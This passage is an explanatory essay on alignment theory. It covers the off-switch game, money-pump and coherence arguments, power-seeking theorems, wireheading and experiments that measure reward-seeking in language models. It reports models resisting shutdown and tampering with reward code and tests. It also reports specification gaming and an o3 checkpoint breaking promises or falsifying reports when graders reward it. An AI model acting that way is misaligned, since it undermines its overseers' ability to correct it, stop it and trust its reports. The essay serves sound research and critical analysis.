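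One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ignoring the switch. Yudkowsky largely agrees, and says that a prior sure to lead a machine to the right values would solve most of the alignment problem. The danger is that a machine could learn everything its prior allows and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, and could learn a great deal about people without ever questioning whether to make paperclips.

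Following Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features makes this failure less likely, since a richer model is less likely to exclude the truth, though it still might. A better reason to keep the switch is that people may know some fact about the world that the machine doesn't, even if it knows exactly what they want.

### What the human can't see

The machine may also know facts that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows:

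| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to let the code run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking her, although she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal. Her choice doesn't always match U because she can't see the code.

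If the human has all the relevant information that the machine has, or the machine can give it to her, the machine can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which only partly closing the information gap, by giving the human more information or the machine less, makes the optimal machine defer less often.

### Recent work on shutdown

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design useful agents that shut down when someone presses a button and don't try to influence whether anyone presses it. One of Thornley's theorems shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome if the button isn't pressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. An emphatic request is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic,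 and an agent that cares about human preferences should respond to it. This repeats the off-switch argument and needs the same bridging premise, because the agent must consider the request better evidence than its own estimate.

Experiments on language models haven't tested that premise. Thorstad describes a study of thirteen models in which the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working despite a shutdown they had been warned about in 88% to 95% of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The models may have inferred something about what people wanted, or they may have followed a clearer instruction.

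A different approach is to remove the agent's preference for staying on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, which leaves their preferences incomplete. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing almost at random between longer and shorter runs. This makes deference independent of what the agent believes about U, but Thorstad argues that it makes the agent give up too much. Such an agent is as likely to choose a short run as a longer one that offers far more coins.

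Humans can have incomplete preferences too. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat this inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer to her. Such forced choices are standard in RLHF. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. When the machine kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary reward model does, it never deferred.

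For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues would give the human's instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on a task could outweigh disobeying it. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Taken literally, it means that the machine would abandon any task to make disobedience slightly less likely. The machine would obey because its designers ranked obedience first, not because it was uncertain about U.

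The off-switch theorem is correct, but the argument for deference holds only under three conditions. The machine's uncertainty must include the possibilities that matter, the human must be less likely than the machine to make a serious mistake, and the machine must have no better way to find out what the human wants. A new assistant booking a hotel for a competent adult may well meet these conditions. They are hardest to meet for a very capable machine that is confident it understands people, and people would most need to be able to switch that machine off.

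## The argument that advanced AI will maximise utility

The off-switch theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected utility. According to an older argument, any sufficiently advanced AI will become such a machine, whatever its designers intended. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design that von Neumann described for economic agents, and gives them drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he added that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

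In outline, the argument is this:

1. If an agent's preferences break the utility axioms, others can exploit it.
2. Advanced AI will rid itself of such weaknesses.
3. So advanced AI will maximise expected utility.
4. So it will have goals in the world.
5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and power.
6. So advanced AI will seek power.

Omohundro (2009) makes most of these arguments in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk. Omohundro argues that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, or it will be "vulnerable to being exploited". An AI that can examine and change itself will have an incentive to "eliminate all irrationalities in itself", unless the drawbacks are too great, and in the limit it will "behave as a rational economic agent". Such AIs, he says, "will want to acquire basic resources", because space, time,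 matter and energy help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, likewise argues that "Most goals require physical and computational resources", so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals related to them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attributes a similar argument for line 3 to Yudkowsky. According to this argument, agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, and the processes that optimise AI systems will penalise those losses until such agents disappear.

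Omohundro doesn't infer line 4 from line 3. The talk defines an intelligent system as one that "is attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", so its main example, a robot that resists being unplugged so that it can win more games of chess, has a goal from the start. Someone who drops this definition and tries to derive the goal from the utility theorem uses "maximise utility" in two senses. In line 3 it means only that some utility function fits the agent's choices, and we saw with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that this doesn't show that the agent has a goal.

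### Pumping money from an agent

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has what it started with, minus three pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

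An agent that knew all three offers in advance would stop after the first. It would foresee that it would accept the last trade, so giving up the quince would ultimately get it an apple, and it prefers the quince. But foresight doesn't protect it from every money pump. Suppose it can buy an apple now for a penny, or wait. If it waits, it can have a free pear, or wait again and choose between a free apple and a free quince. At the last stage it would pick the quince, so at the second stage it would take the pear, which it prefers to a quince. It therefore sees its present choice as between a pear and an apple that costs a penny, and it buys the apple, although it could have had one for free by waiting twice.

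Line 1 is therefore well supported for agents with cyclic preferences, provided that they value money. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require much more than the absence of cycles. An agent that violates the continuity axiom may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of something terrible, which is odd but isn't a sure loss. An agent that violates independence may pay to throw a switch and then pay again to throw it back. In the discussion under the online post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant objects that this is a sure loss only if the stated probabilities are correct, since someone might think that throwing the switch changes the odds. Another replies that the money pump requires only some events with well-understood probabilities, such as fair coin tosses.

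The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) has made the most extensive attempt to derive all four axioms in this way. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he first gives a money-pump argument for completeness and then relies on completeness to argue for the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the others are left unsupported.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

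Suppose an agent prefers a violin with its bow (A) to the same violin without the bow (A−), and ranks a telescope (B) neither above nor below either of them. The agent's preferences are incomplete, because it has no common scale for astronomy and music. This differs from indifference, since an agent that was indifferent between the telescope and the violin with its bow would have to prefer the telescope to the violin alone.

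A trader offers the agent the telescope in exchange for the violin and bow. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers the violin alone for the telescope, and again the agent may accept. It has now gone from A to A− and lost the bow, though it never chose something it ranked below what it had.

The agent doesn't have to make both trades, though. Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once our agent has traded the violin and bow for the telescope, it will refuse to trade the telescope for the violin alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the violin to the telescope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal choice rule under which agents with incomplete preferences can't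 be exploited by money pumps.

The agent can follow the rule if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the telescope is only on loan, and the agent will later have to choose between the violin alone and nothing. Both are worse than the violin and bow it gave up, so it won't be able to follow the rule. An agent that knew this would have kept the violin and bow. An agent that didn't know may end up worse off, but so may a perfect utility maximiser that doesn't know what is coming.

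Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. Our agent violates this principle. When it holds the telescope, it may accept the violin alone if it never had the bow, but not if it gave the bow up. As Tarsney notes, a standard utility maximiser ignores its past choices and picks the branch with the highest expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Thornley's and Petersen's arguments count strongly against Gustafsson's principle, and add that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, line 2 is a prediction about machines. A machine can easily keep a record of what it has turned down, and we would need a reason to think that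 advanced AI won't use one.

Yudkowsky has replied to Thornley that if an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes the money pump, and the agent won't object. This reply equivocates on "no preference". The agent ranks neither good above the other, but it doesn't follow that it will accept every swap between them, and Thornley's rule prevents it from doing so.

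Yudkowsky also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful agent that doesn't maximise expected utility and yet wastes nothing, since a rock is also safe from money pumps but poses no threat. Others have objected that an agent with a gap, once it follows the rule, is hardly different from a utility maximiser. After the first swap, our agent acts as if it ranked the telescope above the violin alone. This is a fair point about an agent with a single gap, but an agent may have many, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a case where they would matter. An assistant that gets a reward for carrying out each instruction, and maximises the total, has an incentive to talk its user into giving easier instructions. If it has complete preferences among histories with the same sequence of instructions, but none between histories with different sequences, the incentive disappears. The agents that Cullen and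 colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs are small working examples, though they are far from powerful.

A better objection to Thornley is that real agents often don't know what they will be offered later. Suppose that an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no preference between X and Z. Offered X or Z, it may take Z. It will then pay a penny to swap Z for Y, and another to swap Y for X, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley's rule would make it refuse Y, even though it prefers Y to Z. If it had known about the later offers, it would have taken X at once. So there is some pressure on an agent to make its strict preferences transitive, but this doesn't push our agent to form a preference between the violin and the telescope.

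### What consistency costs

Line 2 would be doubtful even if every axiom had its own money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like a utility maximiser can have drawbacks and has only limited benefits. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Meeting the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or a trader with better information.

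Companies have survived fierce competition without eliminating cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three factory sites X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then different majorities of the board prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Consistency also takes computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't feasibly compute choices that both meet the axioms and maximise its utility, so it has to approximate.

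An agent might also dislike the change needed to break the cycle in its preferences. The fruit trader would have to drop one preference, say the one for quinces over apples. If it builds a successor that prefers apples to quinces, that successor will pay to exchange quinces for apples. The current agent would consider this paying to make things worse.

AI Impacts lists the conditions under which the danger of exploitation would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden in relations between thousands of preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must respond by becoming more consistent, rather than concluding that losing money is fine because each trade was an improvement. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Developers or owners could alter them instead, but they would mainly want the system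 to share their own preferences, which would make it only as consistent as they are. Omohundro's talk allows for some of this, since it makes the incentive depend on cost.

### From a utility function to a goal

No fixed ranking of violins and telescopes explains the choices of an agent that follows Thornley's rule, because those choices depend on what the agent has turned down. But we could still describe the agent with a utility function over whole histories. A history in which it gives up the bow and gets nothing back would have a low utility.

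The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have pointed out that this move works for anything. Take any rule π that selects one action in each situation, and define a utility function over histories h as follows:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ selects} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no system can do better. So whatever a system does, it maximises the expectation of some utility function. AI Impacts mentions Shah's example of an agent that twitches on the ground, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this is true even of an "agent" that does nothing. It is also true of the fruit trader, since we can assign the highest utility to the history in which it pays three pennies for its own apple.

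If line 3 allows utility functions over histories, it is true of advanced AI, but it is equally true of a rock, so line 4 doesn't follow. If line 3 allows only functions over outcomes such as fruit and money, line 4 is much more plausible, but line 3 then needs the premise that the AI cares only about outcomes of that kind. The fact that an AI avoids exploitation can't establish that premise, because we can't tell whether someone has exploited an agent until we know what the agent counts as a loss.

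Omohundro gives a separate reason to expect an AI to contain a utility function. An AI that rewrites its own code needs to make sure that later versions will still serve its present goals, so it has reason to state those goals clearly and protect that statement from changes. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a key assumption here, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. This is a reasonable guess about a system that has goals and can redesign itself, but it doesn't explain how a system without goals would acquire them.

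The best reply to Shah and Ngo is that the claim has content once we specify what the agent cares about. If we know that a system wants fruit and money, then trading in a circle is a loss, and eliminating the cycle makes the system more effective. AI Impacts argues that a system under pressure to be consistent will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to start valuing some particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as a car makes more progress when two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns at the wheel. On this view, greater consistency usually makes a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

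This is plausible, but it assumes that the system already has ordinary goals. Nobody has found a general restriction on utility functions that would make that assumption unnecessary. A participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three and rejects them all. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to concern only states of the world would exclude the preferences of people who would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring humans to be able to understand it would exclude an AI that pursued the values of an octopus. It is easier to find a restriction that suits one system. For a program that trades shares, we can count only money, but we know to do this because we know how people built the program and what they use it for.

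Even when we know that a system pursues outcomes, its behaviour may not reveal which ones, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sets a pizza down on a busy road. The drone's goal may be to put pizzas in traffic, or it may have a bad map.

### Theorems about power

According to line 5, if an agent does have goals, we can predict something about it without knowing what those goals are. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described Omohundro's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built a formal model in which an agent moves resources between separate regions of its world.

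Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems in 2021 about an agent that moves through a finite set of states and maximises a discounted sum of rewards that depend on the state. In a simplified example, a robot can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can pick one of three rooms, and the reward depends only on where it ends up. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. So for three quarters of the assignments, the best policy avoids shutdown.

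In these theorems, "most" refers to ways of shuffling rewards among states, and the conclusion is about the policies that are optimal for those rewards. Developers don't shuffle rewards at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, the best policy is to go left, even though 18 other assignments favour going right. The theorems also don't show whether training will find an optimal policy, or whether the trained system will behave in new surroundings as if the reward function were its goal. Thorstad examined this literature in 2024 and, according to Tarsney, argued that the theorems don't strongly support worries about catastrophe.

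Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the claim while assuming less about the agent's goals and surroundings. In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome, and it maximises the expected value of a randomly chosen utility function over those outcomes. The process that chooses the function treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

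In the simplest case, one position makes available every lottery that another does, and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position, which gives it more power. If that position extends the range of available lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing.

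The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but still have consequences, such as the willingness to take risks. A greater limitation is that real options rarely include everything their rivals offer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and get an equal chance of the other three. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. Which position is better depends on the agent's utility function, as these expected utilities show:

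| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose unless we know something about their goals. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which no utility maximiser would rank below any other position. Something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. Line 5 is therefore much more informative about an AI with a good chance of dominating everyone else than about one that has to live among many rivals, where a bid for power is risky and closes off other options.

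These results can't repair the earlier lines, because Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes, and is sceptical of the money-pump arguments for that assumption. The random function represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have random ones. If we have evidence about a system's goals, for instance that developers successfully trained it to dislike taking control, we can no longer rely on a result about random agents to predict its behaviour. Tarsney also says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so the argument can matter even if it isn't a proof.

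### Pressure towards coherence

The argument fails to show that the utility axioms lead to power-seeking. Money pumps don't establish all the axioms, and a utility function that merely fits a system's behaviour isn't a goal. A weaker claim holds under certain conditions. Suppose an AI system already has preferences about things it can gain or lose, its inconsistencies often make it lose those things, and its developers, its competitors or the system itself can detect and remove the inconsistencies. Later versions of the system will then tend to waste less, and a utility function over those things will tend to describe their behaviour better.

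Levine gives roughly this argument, suggesting that competition may over time "select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective", even if nobody designed them that way. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests that this pressure grows with capability. Humans are fairly goal-directed but only partly meet the axioms, and the first AIs with roughly human abilities may be similar. Far more capable AIs may come closer to meeting them fully. The pressure should be strongest against cycles in an agent's preferences, which waste resources directly, and weak or absent against gaps, which an agent can manage by remembering what it has turned down.

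Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may act "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". The pressure also applies only to systems that already have preferences. Evidence that a system has preferences has to come from how developers trained it and what it does across many situations.

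## The argument that trained AI will want reward

If a utility function that fits a system's behaviour doesn't reveal what the system is after, perhaps its training does. Textbooks introduce reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, and developers now use it to train most advanced AI systems. The argument from there is short:

1. Reinforcement learning maximises reward.
2. So a system trained by reinforcement learning maximises reward.
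3. A system can get the most reward by controlling whatever computes it.
4. So a capable enough system will seize control of its reward.

Researchers call this outcome wireheading, by analogy with rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. It would be dangerous because people might try to take back control of the reward, and the AI would then have a reason to stop them.

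In the first line, "maximises" describes a training algorithm, which adjusts a policy so that its return tends to rise. In the second, it could mean only that the policy collects a lot of reward, whatever its aims. The fourth line needs a third sense, in which the system represents reward and chooses its actions to get more of it. The policy-gradient update doesn't guarantee this, since our one-parameter policy learned to flatter people without receiving its reward as an input. The argument therefore needs the added premise that training makes reward a goal of the system.

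### What its proponents wrote

Critics of this argument often target Yudkowsky's 2022 "List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In one item, he says that current methods, so far as they work at all, can aim a system only at functions of its sense data and its reward, and that a powerful enough optimiser of such a function would kill everyone to keep control of its reward button. But in another, he denies that training on an exact objective produces a system that pursues it, and points out that humans don't pursue genetic fitness. Read together, the two items describe what would happen if the method worked as designed, without claiming that it will.

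Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argued for line 4 from stated assumptions. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses. Its reward could be the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises, it has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it.

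This argument doesn't equivocate, because it is premised on an agent that plans rationally towards a goal it learns from reward data. Its other premises are that the agent has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended and loses little by testing that hypothesis against the alternative. Anyone who applies the conclusion to a chatbot has to show that training produces an agent of this kind.

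In a 2025 paper, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues treat an AI's tampering with its reward and goal misgeneralisation as separate dangers. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. If that can happen, a desire for reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Bengio nonetheless has a reputation for holding that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition.

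### Turner's reply

Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, gave the best-known reply in 2022. Turner argued that reward in training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy it. Your brain then makes you more likely to repeat the thoughts that got you there, such as "the shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". If you had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would grow stronger too, but people are usually thinking about pizza and friends.

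Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward". For example, someone might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so the button strengthens those routines. Later, the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It could predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future, but that isn't a reason to press it unless the robot already cares about the button.

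Turner also answers the objection that training selects for systems that get high reward, and must therefore select for systems that want it. Selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception.

Selection also can't distinguish between goals that always coincide in training. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the place that contains the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching that place and approaching red things. Turner expects an agent to acquire one of these correlated goals before it acquires the goal of reward. An agent that cares about tidiness and understands its own training would then avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer tidies up.

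Some theorems prove that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state often enough. If people learned that way, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it. Real agents don't explore so thoroughly, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Turner claimed less in this reply than people often assume. Turner accepted that an explicit reward maximiser, such as AIXI (Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent), would wirehead. Turner also thought that trained agents might care about reward to some degree, as people care about pleasure. Many people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza, without the pizza, over a real pizza that gave them no pleasure.

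### Objections to the reply

One objection is that Turner was correcting a mistake that specialists don't make. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished the objective developers train on from any objective the trained system pursues. Vladimir Mikulik argued in an online essay the same year that a system optimised *by* a reward function need not be optimising *for* it. Experiments later confirmed this. In a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin.

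This objection concedes Turner's main point about line 2, but it matters for the charge of equivocation, because a specialist who writes that an agent "maximises reward" may be stating the problem the algorithm is meant to solve. Turner, who has a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, replied that many researchers do believe the stronger claim, and admitted to having believed it.

A more serious objection rests on the variety of modern training. In a single game, reaching the coin, running right and getting reward all coincide. But a language model may train on thousands of tasks, such as writing code, solving equations and summarising documents. Few simple aims would do well on all of them, but "find out what the grader wants and provide it" would. Turner noticed this possibility in 2022, but answered that a broad curriculum selects just as strongly for doing each task as for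 wanting reward.

The evolution analogy is also weaker for language models, though it does show that the general inference is invalid. Our ancestors couldn't have pursued genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### Three claims in place of one

In a later essay, Turner accepted this last point and withdrew the argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. The argument may hold for a robot that learns from scratch, or for a child who learns to love people long before learning any neuroscience. But a pretrained language model may already produce thoughts about reward, and training can strengthen them.

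The later essay also divides the original position into three claims:

- A trained system doesn't pursue reward just by definition.
- Reward functions, as developers really use them, don't represent goals.
- Reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly try to increase their reward signal.

Turner still defends the first two claims. The first is right, for the reasons we've seen. The second is too strong if it means that a reward function can never specify what designers want, since Bowling and colleagues' theorem gives exact conditions under which one can. But it is a reasonable warning about practice, because designers also use reward to guide learning, as in the corridor example with shaping rewards.

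The third claim is a prediction. Turner now considers it less certain than in 2022, partly because models' training text portrays clever AIs as always seeking reward, and models may come to imitate the stereotype. AI systems often engage in "reward hacking", but this does not by itself refute the prediction, because an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues used that term for two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, as when a programmer's assistant writes the expected answers into its code so that the tests pass. Turner argues that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming. To infer from it that models want their reward signal is another equivocation, this time on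 "reward hacking".

As evidence about reward optimisation, Turner cites a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, at first through flattery and finally by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. Turner reports that it modified the code in 8 of about 33,000 trials, but Denison and colleagues report 45 of 32,768, in 7 of which the model also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit.

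The correct figure is still only about one trial in 730, which supports Turner's view that this model had no strong drive to tamper. But a version that hadn't trained on the earlier, simpler tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Learning to game those tasks had apparently made tampering slightly more likely, although nobody had rewarded the model for tampering.

Turner has also said what would refute the third claim. When a system could either get more reward or complete the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward at least 70% of the time and in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and it would have to have learned to do so through ordinary training, with no instruction to maximise reward. As some readers of the later essay have replied, a system that wanted its work to *pass* at any cost could be dangerous for much the same reasons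 without ever meeting this demanding standard.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell why a model does what its grader rewards, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score will usually give the same reply. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, since "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be a loose way of saying "to do this well", or a phrase the model learned from its training data.

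In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't rely on such statements. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what will score well guide its actions. "Grader" here covers the reward model used in training, a program that marks a test, and a monitor that checks the model's work after release.

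Telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may treat the statement as a trap. One model in the study chose what users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by further training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described what various authorities preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

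For example, Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the model. The first learned that the grader G rewards a feature *f* while another authority D, such as users, prefers the opposite. The second learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy's code has the feature, then

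$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always followed the grader would use comprehensions every time in the first condition and never in the second, for a gap of +100 percentage points. The gap would be −100 for a model that always followed users, and 0 for one that kept a fixed style regardless of either. Since a model that already uses a feature 98% of the time has little room to use it more, the researchers mostly compared log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), instead of percentages.

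They applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 altered models, covering three features of coding style and the six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

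Coding style is trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its work without that tool. In one condition, the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

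| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they taught it to lie. The large change came in the other condition, where it learned that the grader rewards honesty and almost stopped breaking its promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both contain a lot about honesty. The late checkpoint's result is still worrying because it suggests that the model is honest mostly when it expects honesty to score well.

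### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed in one comparison, where the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training rather than to the test, and note that the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

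They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. As the shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains, a model may cheat this way without any thought about reward, because it has learned a narrow habit such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well if it expects good behaviour to score well. But if a model has learned to cheat flexibly, we might expect it to care more about its grader in general. The average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which is consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less fully.

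Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that on tasks designed to tempt them, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in about 40%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between tasks that are easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is direct evidence, which a record of choices alone can't provide, that the representation helped produce the behaviour.

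The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is much narrower, since it comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the growth with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find it. The growth may depend on the model or on how it was trained. Alternatively, the documents may not have influenced the model as intended, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own procedure many times and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

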